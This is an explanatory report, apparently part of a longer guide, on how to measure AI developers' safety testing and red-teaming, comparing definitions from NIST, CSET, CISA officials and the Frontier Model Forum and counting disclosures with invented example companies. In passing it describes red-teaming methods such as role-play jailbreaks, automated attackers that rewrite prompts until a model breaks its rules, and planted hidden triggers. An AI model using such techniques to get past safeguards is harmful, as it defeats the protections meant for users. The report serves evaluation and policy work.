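# Measuring how much safety testing and red-teaming AI developers do

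## What a figure for safety testing can and cannot show

AI developers, the organisations that train AI models or build products on them, test their models for safety by looking for ways a model could do harm or help a person do it. Governments, customers and researchers want to know how common this testing is and how much outsiders take part in it, and several groups have tried to measure both. Some count the test results that companies publish, others send companies questionnaires, and a few examine a company's internal records.

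Figures on safety testing can differ widely depending on what they count. SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm in California, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026 and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, The Indian Express reported. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, grades nine leading developers. Five of them answered its questionnaire, and four of those five reported external testing (testing by people outside the developer) before they released their leading model.

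The two figures do not conflict, even though one seems to show that hardly any developers test and the other that nearly all do. SemiAnalysis counted releases and looked for publicly available results. The Institute counted companies, asked each about a single model and accepted their answers. SemiAnalysis also covered none of the four companies that answered yes to the Institute: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, is the only company that both answered the Institute and fell within the SemiAnalysis count, and it answered no. A developer that hired outside testers for its flagship model and then released thirty smaller versions without saying anything about safety would count as one yes in the Institute's tally, but would add thirty releases with no results to a count like SemiAnalysis's.

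### What developers test, and when

Broadly, a safety evaluation is any planned test of whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful. In a simple one, testers ask the model for dangerous instructions or abusive content and see whether it refuses, suggests something safer or complies, according to a November 2026 Business Standard account of company practice. In red-teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make the system fail, for instance by presenting a forbidden request as role-play, though researchers disagree about how much else the term covers. Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could contribute to grave harm, for instance by giving serious help to someone planning a cyberattack or building a biological weapon.

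Even within one company, safety testing can cover very different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports tests of help with chemical and biological weapons, political bias, conversations about suicide, resistance to hostile instructions hidden in material the model reads, and whether the model misleads its users. Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and brought in outsiders for some. The statement that a developer "does safety testing" would be as true of a company that had only checked for political bias as of one that did all of this.

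Testing also happens at several points in a model's life. During training, developers save copies of the unfinished model, called snapshots, and can test each one. Some tests take place before staff start using the model, which is often before its public release. In a system card from April 2026, Anthropic described monitoring the model's behaviour during training and assessing it before internal deployment. Developers then test the version they mean to release. After release, they can continue testing and watch how people use the model. OpenAI set up a public page of evaluation results to update over time because system cards "describe safety metrics at launch", as it put it in a statement quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*.

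A count depends on whether it includes results published after launch. SemiAnalysis found results for 31 releases, but only nine had them by launch, so counting only those nine lowers the share from 3.6% to 1.1%.

The meaning of a testing figure also depends on whether the testers tested a model or a product. A model is the trained system itself, defined by its weights, which are the numbers set during training. A product is what a customer uses, which combines a model with filters, standing instructions, tools and an interface. One model can sit behind several products. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights. Anthropic offers Fable to everyone, with extra safeguards that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, and offers Mythos to vetted customers with looser safeguards. Mythos also powers Claude Security, a product that scans code for weaknesses.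 A tally would record all this as one case if it counted models and two if it counted named releases.

Test results can also differ between a model and a product built on it. Anthropic found that its model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, its chat site, where it runs under standing safety instructions. A result for the bare model may therefore not hold for the product, and a company that builds on another developer's model may have run no tests of its own.

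Much of the public evidence comes from system cards (some developers call them model cards), which developers publish with their models to report tests and limits. The cards vary widely in detail. Anthropic's September 2026 card runs to more than 200 pages. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), a paper about models whose weights anyone can download, found that the safety sections of many cards rely on broad warnings, such as that the model "may generate harmful content", with no account of how anyone tested it. Counting all cards therefore gives a much higher figure than counting only those that include test results.

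### Done, recorded, disclosed, checked

Figures for safety testing tend to combine four separate stages. First, someone runs a test on some version of the model. The developer then records internally what the testers ran, on which version, and what the result was. Next, the developer publishes the result. Finally, someone else checks it by repeating the test, running a comparable one, or going through the developer's records.

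Fenwick, an invented developer, releases a chat model in March. In January, two of its engineers spend an afternoon trying to get the model to write malicious code. They fix the problems they find but write nothing down. In February, a staff biologist measures how much the model helps with questions about weapons, and Fenwick records the scores but doesn't publish them. Fenwick also sends the model 2,000 harmful requests and publishes the refusal rate in its system card. The card also includes results for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. In April, a university group repeats the jailbreak test and gets nearly the same result.

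| Fenwick's test | Done | Recorded | Disclosed | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious code | Yes | No | No | No |
| Biological weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Harmful requests | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jailbreaks | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Fenwick's staff would say that it tests for biological risk, while a reader of its published documents would find no sign of such testing, and neither would be lying. A compliance officer who relied on Fenwick's own files might wrongly tell a surveyor that it does not test for malicious code.

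Real developers leave similar gaps. Before releasing its Astra model, OpenAI described some of its work on cybersecurity risks and said that the system card would give details of its safety testing at launch. Until then, outsiders knew about the testing but could not read its full results. According to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), DeepSeek states in a general document that it carries out safety evaluations and adversarial tests. Such a statement gives no result for any particular model, and SemiAnalysis did not count statements of this kind. The newsletter ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated institute, tested Chinese models and left most of their names off the results.

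Outsiders can test a model before its developer discloses anything. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Z.ai's model GLM-5.2 and found that its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison. A researcher who counted only Z.ai's publications would miss this result.

Few test results of any kind are reported by more than one party, though. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 49,865 pairings of a model with a benchmark (a standard test with a fixed way of scoring) and found that 98.2% of them had a score from only one party. This suggests how rarely a developer's score can be compared with anyone else's, but it isn't a rate for safety testing, because the collection includes tests of general ability and the one party reporting is sometimes an outsider.

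### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence for a safety-testing figure can come from three sources: public documents, questionnaires and audits. They differ in which of the four stages they show.

Public documents, such as system cards, technical reports and release notes, are the easiest evidence to get, and they show what developers disclosed. If the developer is honest, a published result means that somebody ran the test and recorded it, but the lack of one is weak evidence that no test was done. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases, and the companies may have tested any number of those privately. A search of documents therefore measures a disclosure rate, which is the share of companies, models or releases with publicly reported testing. This rate can serve as a floor for how much testing took place, but the documents can't show how far the true figure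 is above it.

A questionnaire can reveal tests that a company did and never published. OpenAI, for example, told the Future of Life Institute that some outside evaluators' findings remain internal. But a questionnaire relies on the company's word. The Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation. Companies can also decline to answer, as four of the nine did, and their practice then remains unknown unless other evidence shows it.

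In an audit, an outside party with access to non-public evidence examines whether a developer's practice matches a stated standard or claim. An auditor at Fenwick could read the biologist's file, rerun the harmful requests and interview the engineers, who might mention the afternoon in January. No other source gives as direct a view of the tests, and the audit itself also serves as a check on the developer. But audits are slow, and each covers one company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that most outside assessments still rest on public information and that real assurance requires access to unpublished information.

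The Institute's index is one of the assessments that rest mainly on public information, although it looks like an inspection report. Seven experts graded the companies using public material and the questionnaire answers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* notes that the grades are averaged expert judgements, not the results of an independent audit.

### Who uses the figures

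Regulators are one audience for these figures. The Institute presents its indicators alongside the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and state laws in California, New York and Illinois, so that its reviewers can see what the companies have promised or must do. A disclosure rate is useful to an official who enforces a duty to publish, but finding out whether companies caught a danger before release requires evidence about the tests they did.

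Buyers use the figures to judge suppliers. eWeek considers the index more useful for comparing how vendors govern themselves than for ranking their products. That seems right, because a hospital choosing a chatbot needs results for the chatbot itself, with its filters and instructions in place, and a grade for the company that trained the underlying model doesn't include those. Researchers use counts to track how reporting changes and to find what is missing from it.

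The companies use the figures to compare themselves with their rivals, and they can also change the figures. Fenwick could raise its disclosure rate by publishing the biologist's scores, without running more tests. It could also double its testing without changing the rate.

Readers may also come across a much higher figure, 98%, which measures expert opinion rather than how much testing anyone did. In the spring of 2023, Jonas Schuett, Noemi Dreksler and colleagues invited 92 experts from leading AI laboratories, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, and 51 replied. AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of mental tasks, and by AGI labs the researchers meant OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Microsoft and Meta. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*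 (2023) reports that 98% of respondents, all but one, agreed somewhat or strongly that laboratories "should commission external red teams before deploying powerful models," as the statement is worded in *New Survey*, the researchers' summary of the work.

The survey cannot show how many laboratories were commissioning external red teams in 2023. Some respondents would have known, since twelve of the 33 who agreed to be named worked at Google DeepMind or Anthropic, but the questions covered only what laboratories ought to do.

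The researchers chose people for their expertise and availability rather than at random, so the 98% describes the opinions of these 51 people and perhaps others like them. The researchers also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. It is easier to favour external red teams in general than to favour a specific number of testers, level of access and length of testing.

Respondents from the laboratories agreed with the list more strongly than the rest, averaging 1.54 on a scale from −2 to 2, against 1.16 for academics and 1.36 for civil society. Perhaps the laboratories were already doing much of what was on the list, since Schuett and colleagues had taken some items from current practice at individual laboratories. Or perhaps a laboratory's employees find it easy to endorse a general principle. Schuett and colleagues treated agreement and adoption as separate, suggesting that laboratories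 check the list for practices they had not yet adopted.

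## Deciding what counts as red-teaming or a safety evaluation

Almost every expert in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted laboratories to commission external red teams, but people who favour red-teaming may have very different work in mind. It could mean specialists spending months trying to get weapons advice out of a model, or an engineer running a list of offensive prompts overnight. Anyone who counts red-teaming has to decide which kinds of work qualify, and published definitions differ.

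### From war games to chatbots

The "red" in "red team" comes from war games. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces it to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. In American Cold War simulations, red stood for the Soviet Union. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) dates the US military's formal use of "red team" to the 1960s. After the attacks of September 2001, the Pentagon set up red teams to challenge accepted views inside the government, hoping to avoid another intelligence failure.

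The term took on a more technical meaning in computer security. In the 1980s, the US National Security Agency had independent evaluators act as attackers and look for weaknesses in classified systems. Security red teams still work in much the same way. They copy the methods of a likely attacker to get into a particular building or network. Feffer and colleagues distinguish this from penetration testing, in which hired experts look for weaknesses in a computer system without necessarily imitating a particular attacker.

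When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, few people in AI knew the term "red-teaming" unless they had worked in the military or in security, according to Majumdar and colleagues. By August 2023, thousands of people were signing up for a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacker conference. They prompted eight language models and tried, for example, to make a model answer a maths problem incorrectly or reveal a made-up credit card number. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, later noted that some experts considered such prompting closer to software stress testing than to red-teaming in the security sense. AI companies were also forming internal teams for similar work. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) describes how the term then spread through industry, regulation and public debate as a name for a method of evaluating models.

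### What the main definitions require

The definitions differ on whether someone must play an adversary, whether a dedicated team must do the work, and how much planning it takes. They also differ on what the testers examine and which harms they look for.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an ...". Its examples of flaws included discriminatory output, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. The order said that red-teaming often happens in a controlled environment and in collaboration with developers, and that dedicated red teams using adversarial methods "most often" do it. These were descriptions of normal practice rather than requirements, so a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system could count as red-teaming without a dedicated team or adversarial methods.

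The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also concluded that the order used red-teaming as an umbrella term that arguably covered penetration tests, automated scanning and bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders for reporting flaws).

The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) still defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* with the opening sentence of the order's definition, but it omits the part about dedicated teams, adversarial methods and kinds of harm. The glossary entry therefore doesn't mention an adversary, although the order described red-teaming as usually involving one.

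The institute has used the term more narrowly in its own testing. NIST (2025) reported on a pilot evaluation that included model testing, red-teaming and field testing as separate types. According to GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, model testing checks whether a system performs as advertised, red-teaming probes adversarial or malicious use, and field testing examines how people realistically use the system. A fixed list of harmful prompts could count as red-teaming under the glossary, but would probably have counted as model testing in the pilot.

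NIST's *Outline* (2025), a plan for a future standard on AI testing and evaluation, acknowledges that some common uses of "red teaming" in AI conflict with one another and with usage in other fields. It also distinguishes "evaluation" from "testing", which people often treat as synonyms. It defines an evaluation as any determination, in numbers or in words, of how far something meets a set of criteria, provided the evaluators define and document their method. Testing is a type of evaluation that follows a strictly specified, repeatable procedure.

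"Safety evaluation" is therefore the natural name for the whole field, with testing in the strict sense as one part of it. The outline's conditions still exclude some real work. The Fenwick engineers who spent an afternoon on malicious code and wrote nothing down would not have carried out an evaluation. An expert who improvises attacks for two weeks and keeps good notes would be evaluating the model, but perhaps not testing it, since nobody could repeat the sessions exactly. That would be hard to reconcile with the glossary, which defines red-teaming as a "testing effort".

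These definitions remain unsettled. At the end of July 2026, NIST had still released only the outline of this standard. In August it published a draft of a different framework, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), and asked for public comment on the draft's definitions of testing and evaluation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, had urged NIST to put adversarial evaluation at the core of the planned standard rather than in an optional appendix.

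Developers wrote their own definition through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Microsoft, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Forum's *What is Red Teaming?* (2023) defines the practice as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs or threats to infrastructure. The definition requires neither an adversary nor a separate team, although the paper describes red-teaming in cybersecurity as emulating realistic attacks. Including capabilities also broadens the term to cover tests that don't necessarily look for a malfunction. For example, a model that can explain how to culture a pathogen may be working as its developer intended.

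Unlike these definitions, the one used by two officials at CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, requires a third party. In *AI Red Teaming*, Spring and Bawa define the practice as "the third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems". Under this definition, attacks on a model by the company's own staff wouldn't count as red-teaming, but a routine benchmark run by an outside laboratory would. Spring and Bawa don't specify how separate the third party must be, and definitions of independence vary. They treat red-teaming as a subset of testing and evaluation, and argue that AI evaluation should build on more than four decades of software testing. They point out that ordinary software has also failed dangerously, as when flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths in the 1980s.

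The standards bodies ISO and IEC may produce an international definition of red-teaming. They registered a project on red-teaming AI systems in April 2025. The planned specification, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 7*, is meant to cover terminology, methods and reporting for all types of AI system, but its registered scope contains no definition that a surveyor could apply. A companion project on systems that generate text, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 8*, treats red-teaming as one method of assessing quality, which in that document includes safety.

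CSET (2025) describes a simpler understanding of red-teaming, common among practitioners, in which testers try to "break" a generative model by getting it to produce unwanted output. Participants from universities, government and companies at a workshop CSET held in December 2024 generally agreed that AI red-teaming involves adversarial methods. According to a footnote, some red-teamers and researchers disagree, arguing that the term has come to cover safety testing in which nobody imitates an adversary.

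| Definition | Adversary | Dedicated team | Structured plan | Target | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Usual, not required | Usual, not required | Required | An AI system | Any flaw or vulnerability, with bias and misuse among the examples |
| NIST glossary | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Required | An AI system | Any flaw or vulnerability |
| Frontier Model Forum | Not required | Not required | Required | AI systems and products, including data and infrastructure | Harmful capabilities and outputs, threats to infrastructure |
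| Spring and Bawa | Not required | A third party | Not mentioned | AI systems | Safety and security |
| Common view, as CSET describes it | Required | A group of testers | Not mentioned | Usually a generative model | Unwanted outputs |

### What developers have called red-teaming

Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University examined what organisations had done under the name of red-teaming. They searched for public reports and news stories and chose six exercises: Microsoft's on Bing Chat, OpenAI's on GPT-4, DeepMind's on Gopher, Anthropic's on Claude 1 and Claude 2, and the DEF CON contest.

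The exercises differed in scope. Anthropic's work on Claude 2 concerned risks to national security, but broader goals, such as finding "harmful" behaviour of any kind, were more common. Some of what evaluators called red-teaming was closer to exploration than attack. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Microsoft ran two rounds of testing, both called red-teaming. In the first, more than 20 specialists in law, policy, security and other fields experimented with the raw GPT-4 model to find as many risks as they could. In the second, more than 50 specialists tested Bing Chat, the product built on GPT-4, with its safeguards in place.

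The structure of the exercises varied as much. Some organisations ran a single round, and others used early results to decide where to look next. For GPT-4, OpenAI recruited 41 outside researchers and professionals in fields from nuclear risk to education. Other organisations used crowds of paid workers or conference visitors. DeepMind used one language model to write questions for Gopher and an automatic scorer to pick out those that drew offensive replies, which yielded about 500,000 questions. The choice of testers affected what they found. In at least one exercise, people with limited time kept returning to topics where harmful output was easy to get, and Feffer and colleagues warn that risks that take longer to expose may go entirely untested.

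The organisations also had no shared criteria for success or for reporting. Only half of the exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. Anthropic released a full set of 38,961 attacks from its work on Claude 1 but kept its national security findings private because it judged them too sensitive. Every exercise revealed problems, but none led to a decision to withhold the model. The developers may have fixed the important problems, but Feffer and colleagues often could not tell because the published accounts included so little about the fixes.

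Research papers showed a similar spread. Feffer and colleagues sorted 104 of them by method. In 42 papers, researchers used AI models to help write or judge the attacks, and in 20, people did everything by hand. Another 14 used programs that alter a prompt repeatedly until the model fails, and 28 targeted a particular weak point, such as the training data or poor support for some languages. Feffer and colleagues take this variety as evidence that "red-teaming" has no agreed meaning. But they also searched for "jailbreak" and included jailbreaking papers because they considered the techniques similar. Some of the 104 papers may therefore never have used the term "red-teaming", which weakens the evidence somewhat.

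Feffer and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that offering red-teaming as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", which reassures people without protecting them much. A regulator who hears that a company red-teamed its model has learned almost nothing about which risks the testers examined or what they could do to the model, and may stop asking. But Feffer and colleagues also concede that red-teaming may be valuable as a "big-tent idea" for many ways of finding and reducing harm, and that companies may do effective work behind closed doors. In all six cases, red-teaming revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The evidence supports their criticism of using the word as an assurance, since the same word covered half-hour crowd tasks and months of expert work. However, six exercises found by searching can't show how common any practice was.

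Feffer and colleagues found that when NIST asked for public comments on red-teaming, even companies with experience of it asked for concrete guidance.

### Practitioners disagree too

Red-teamers describe their work in different ways. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China for *Organization Matters*, recruiting them through social and professional networks and then through referrals. The group included in-house testers, contractors, engineers who red-teamed alongside their main job, a product manager and university researchers. More than half had been red-teaming for less than a year.

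Contractors at outsourcing firms saw their job as standing in for hackers and finding security flaws. An in-house tester at a technology company said he was there to evaluate how systems and users reacted, and "not here just to attack or steal information". A risk-management expert compared red-teaming to content moderation done in advance. At a social media platform, one participant's team monitored the comments an AI system wrote under users' posts, and each member had a list of keywords to watch for. Several people attacked a system and also proposed repairs, which are traditionally the job of the defending blue team.

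Some of this disagreement comes from how Ren and colleagues chose their sample. They counted moderating harmful AI content as relevant experience, so somebody was likely to describe red-teaming as moderation. They also left out two people who red-teamed AI systems in textile manufacturing, because that work was about substandard textiles rather than harm to users. Those two would have qualified under NIST's glossary, which has no condition about users.

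The seventeen interviews suggest that a questionnaire asking only whether a company red-teams its models wouldn't distinguish between different practices. The contractor who imitates hackers and the employee with the keyword list could both answer yes. The interviews can't show what share of practitioners hold each view.

### Testing only what already exists

Majumdar and colleagues object that most of these definitions have testers start with a system that has already been built. They regard red-teaming as critical thinking by a multidisciplinary team that questions a project from its conception. At that stage the team might ask whether the problem needs AI at all, who would benefit from the system and how someone could misuse it. It would ask similar questions during design, data collection, development, deployment and maintenance, until the system is retired. Testing the finished model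 is a small part of this process, and Majumdar and colleagues argue that developers who do only that miss red-teaming's original, pre-emptive purpose.

The Chinese interviews give the argument some support. Ren and colleagues found that red-teaming often took place after a company had developed its product and shortly before release, too late for the findings to have much influence on the early design.

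The appeal to red-teaming's original purpose is less convincing, because the practice has more than one origin. Military planners used red teams to question plans before anyone carried them out, but the security agency's evaluators in the 1980s probed existing systems, and AI developers took the term mainly from computer security. The argument about consequences is stronger, because a team that sees only the finished model cannot easily question the decision to build it.

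This wider meaning is hard to use in a count. If a red team persuaded a developer to abandon a project at the planning stage, there would be no model or system card, so a search of releases would miss that work, even though it may have been very effective. Interviews or internal records might reveal it. A researcher who relies on published documents mostly has to count tests of finished models, and should define the term to match.

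### The case for a broad definition and for a narrow one

The best reason for a broad definition is that much harm involves no attacker. A person who asks a chatbot about a job application may get discriminatory advice without trying to trick it, and a definition that required an adversary would exclude tests for this. A broad definition can also bring in people with no training in attacking systems. According to the Digital Government Hub's summary, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* argues for an approach that centres on public involvement and goes beyond technical stress tests.

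The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that US legal protections for good-faith security researchers may not cover people who probe a model for biased or abusive output, and it asked the government to extend them. It also welcomed the order's recognition that such probing is useful.

In its essay after the DEF CON contest, CSET argued that a definition of red-teaming limited to prompting leaves out model theft, training-data poisoning and every AI system that doesn't take written instructions. It noted that Google described its own red-teaming as including attempts to copy a model and plant hidden triggers in it, and that NVIDIA's description covered the whole development process and included tabletop exercises.

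The case for a narrow definition starts from the fact that different tests show different things. A benchmark gives the rate at which a model refuses a fixed set of requests. An adversary who adapts to each refusal may find a way past the safeguards. CSET pointed out in 2025 that a successful attack proves a weakness exists, but a failed one doesn't prove that there is none. Capability tests measure what a model can do when it cooperates. CSET also found that people often use "red-teaming" interchangeably with "capability elicitation", its term for tests of what a system can do. Someone told only that red-teaming took place can't know which kind of test it was.

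A loose term also lets a company choose the least demanding activity that qualifies. In its essay after DEF CON, CSET warned regulators that a testing requirement is "wide open for interpretation" if it conflates red-teaming with AI testing in general and no common definition exists. A developer required to red-team could claim to comply by running only a refusal benchmark. The confusion can also do harm if officials treat an adversarial exercise as all the testing a model needs. CSET described red-teaming as one phase in a broader process of looking for failures.

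CSET wanted red-teaming to cover security as well as safety, but to use a narrow enough set of methods that it stayed distinct from other testing. Much of the dispute over breadth confuses the choice of targets with the choice of methods. A definition could cover servers, models and training data and still count only tests that involve an attack.

A narrow definition of red-teaming is better for counting, because researchers who record only that a company "red-teams" can't later separate its benchmarks, adversarial exercises and capability tests. If they record each type separately, they can add them together under "safety evaluation" when a total is needed. The broad term may still be useful for organising work inside a company or inviting the public to take part.

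### Six activities under three definitions

Suppose that Fenwick does six things for its next model:

- Its engineers send the model a fixed list of 2,000 plainly worded harmful requests and record how often it refuses.
- Eight outside specialists spend two weeks, under a written plan, trying to get past the safeguards.
- Its engineers set up a second language model that keeps rewriting prompts until the chat model breaks its rules.
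- After release, it runs a bug bounty that pays members of the public for each new way round the safeguards.
- It hires a security firm for a penetration test of the network where it stores the model's weights.
- Its staff biologist gives the model a set of laboratory problems to see how much it knows, without trying to trick it.

NIST's glossary entry on AI red-teaming requires only a structured effort to find flaws in an AI system. CSET described a common view that testers must act as adversaries and try to make the model misbehave. Spring and Bawa's definition requires a third party.

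| Fenwick's activity | NIST glossary | Adversary against the model | Spring and Bawa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful-prompt benchmark | Yes | No | No |
| Two-week expert exercise | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated attacker | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bug bounty after release | Arguably | Yes | Yes |
| Network penetration test | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Biology capability test | Arguably | No | No |
| Total | 3 to 6 | 3 | 3 |

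The uncertain cases depend on words that the glossary leaves open to interpretation. A bug bounty has rules and payments, but participants look wherever they like, so it may not be "structured". The penetration test counts if an AI system includes the network around it, and the biology test counts if dangerous knowledge is a flaw. The Frontier Model Forum's definition would make both tests clearer cases, because it names threats to infrastructure and harmful capabilities.

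Fenwick scores three under both of the other definitions. The automated attacker counts only under the definition that requires an adversary, and the penetration test only under the one that requires a third party. Two surveyors could therefore each report that Fenwick carried out three red-teaming activities but agree on just two of them. If Fenwick paid an outside laboratory to send the same 2,000 requests, its count under Spring and Bawa's definition would rise to four, even though the tests would be the same.

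In its broad sense, "safety evaluation" covers five of the six. It excludes the penetration test, which checks whether an intruder could steal the model rather than how the model behaves.

The choice of definition has a different effect when counting companies. Fenwick red-teams under all three definitions, because its expert exercise always qualifies. Suppose there are two more invented developers, Harrow and Colby. Harrow's own staff run a harmful-prompt benchmark and a biology test, and do nothing else. Colby's only activity is a penetration test by an outside firm. On a generous reading of NIST's glossary, all three companies red-team. If the definition requires an adversary against the model, only Fenwick does, and the rate falls to one in three. If it requires a third party, Fenwick and Colby qualify, and the rate is two in three.

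## Counting tests reported in public documents

After settling on a definition, a researcher can start by counting the tests that developers report in public documents. The researcher usually begins by listing the cases, deciding what counts as one case, and setting how much a developer must reveal before a case is counted. Much of the result depends on these choices, which are made before reading any documents. The researcher then searches the documents, codes what turns up, has a second person check the work, and gives the companies a chance to correct mistakes.

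Two counts are detailed enough to follow through these steps. One is SemiAnalysis's review of Chinese releases, published in October 2026. The other is from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which examined what developers had published about 30 AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with limited human involvement.

### Choosing the cases

SemiAnalysis listed the releases of nine companies. According to Arab 48, 741 of the 857 releases were models meant for products and 116 were research models. The reviewers recorded each model's release date and licence, and whether anyone could download its weights.

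Excluding research models from the count would change the rate little, though a developer might argue for it because few people expect a safety report with an experiment. Even if all 31 releases with published results were product models, the rate would rise only from 3.6% to 4.2%. If some of the 31 were research models, the rate for products would be lower.

Staufer and colleagues started from products and were much more selective. They asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to search for candidates, then applied their own criteria to the 95 results. An agent had to work with little supervision, handle general tasks and be open to members of the public who couldn't program. It also had to count as important because many people searched for it, because its developer was worth at least $1 billion, or because the developer had signed certain safety commitments. Thirty products passed: 12 chat applications,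 5 agents that operate a browser or a device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents for office work.

Neither list is a representative sample of AI developers. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria favour well-funded companies and established products, and such companies probably publish more than small ones. SemiAnalysis's list probably has the opposite bias, because it includes minor versions that a company may release with little documentation.

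### One release or five

Developers often release a model in several sizes and then update each of them. Some give every version its own name and page, while others put the whole family under one name. For this reason, SemiAnalysis warned against using the companies' disclosure rates to rank them on safety.

Suppose Fenwick trains a model in five sizes, releases each under its own name and publishes jailbreak results only for the largest. Its disclosure rate is 20%, because one of its five named models has published results. Harrow does the same work but releases all five sizes under one name, so its rate is 100%.

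SemiAnalysis did not apply a flagship model's result to its variants. This is defensible, because a small model may be vulnerable to attacks that a larger one from the same family resists, and a buyer of the small model would want to know. But the rule also lowers a company's rate every time it releases another size, however well it tested the original.

The effect of the opposite rule depends on how many variants each result would cover, which the press accounts of the review don't report. If each of the 31 results also covered four variants with no results of their own, 155 of the 857 releases (18%) would qualify. With nine such variants each, 310 (36%) would. For more than half to qualify, each result would have to cover an average of 14 releases.

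Counting by developer makes a bigger difference. The 31 releases could all belong to one company or be spread over all nine, so the share of developers that had published at least one result is between 11% and 100%. The share of current flagship models with results could be anything from none to all, because the 31 may include every current flagship or only older and smaller models. A table listing the 31 releases by company and model would give both shares.

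### How much a developer must reveal

SemiAnalysis accepted either a number or a substantive conclusion if it concerned a named model and dealt with harmful output, jailbreaks, toxicity, privacy, refusals or dangerous capabilities. This standard is low in one respect, since a single toxicity score would meet it, but it excludes a bare statement that the company evaluated the model for safety.

Of the 857 releases reviewed, SemiAnalysis found qualifying results for 31 and no safety disclosure for 813. The other 13 must have had a disclosure that didn't qualify. These were most likely general assurances, but they could also have been results that covered a whole family without naming a model. Neither The Indian Express nor Arab 48 describes them. If the 13 counted, the rate would be 44 in 857, or 5.1%.

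That is still a modest rise, but general claims can increase a count by more. A researcher who accepted DeepSeek's general statement about its safety evaluations as evidence for each of its models would count all of them as "disclosed" based on one sentence.

According to SemiAnalysis, no major Chinese developer had met the stricter threshold of releasing a frontier text model (one of the most capable of its time) along with public tests of dangerous capabilities covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of human control.

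| Rule applied to the SemiAnalysis data | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Result for the named model, public by launch | 9 of 857 releases | 1.1% |
| Result for the named model, public at any time | 31 of 857 releases | 3.6% |
| Any safety disclosure | 44 of 857 releases | 5.1% |
| Each result also covers four variants (hypothetical) | 155 of 857 releases | 18% |
| Each result also covers nine variants (hypothetical) | 310 of 857 releases | 36% |
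| Developers with a result for at least one model | 1 to 9 of 9 developers | 11% to 100% |
| Developers with public tests of a frontier text model in all three dangerous areas | 0 of 9 developers | 0% |

Someone choosing a model on launch day could not have used the 22 results published later. Counting them also favours older models, since a model released in 2022 had years for results to appear, while one released in August 2026 had only weeks before the review closed on 15 September. A fairer rule would give every model the same period after release, such as six months, and leave out models too recent to have completed it.

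These rates don't show whether Chinese developers disclose less than American ones, because SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for the United States. The Indian Express noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have published safety reports or cards for some of their major launches. But American companies also release small variants, so it would be unfair to compare a count of all Chinese releases with an impression of American flagship models.

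### Searching the documents

For each release, SemiAnalysis's reviewers looked through the model card, launch notes and technical reports. A quick search can easily miss a disclosure. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* reports that DeepSeek published a statistic deep in its technical papers showing that attackers got past its model's safeguards up to three times as often as with equivalent models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI. A researcher who read only the model's download page could have wrongly recorded that DeepSeek had disclosed nothing.

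Staufer and colleagues used a wider range of sources. They read product documentation, company blogs, help pages and the "trust centres" where firms post security certificates and reports of penetration tests, and they watched demonstration videos. Where they could, they opened accounts and looked at the products, but they ran no experiments on them. They also archived every web page they cited. Companies revise their pages, and without an archived copy a later reader may be unable to tell whether the researchers made an error or the page changed.

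A count can also miss tests reported in languages it doesn't cover. Staufer and colleagues covered English and Mandarin, and had two native Chinese speakers review their findings on safety frameworks. They warned that they might understate the practice of companies that publish mainly in other languages. The agents they studied included products from Germany and Norway.

### Why "none found" differs from "none"

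Staufer and colleagues filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, 1,350 in all. They used three labels where they had nothing to describe. "None found" meant they had seen no public information, "none" meant they had confirmed an absence, and "not applicable" meant the question made no sense for that agent.

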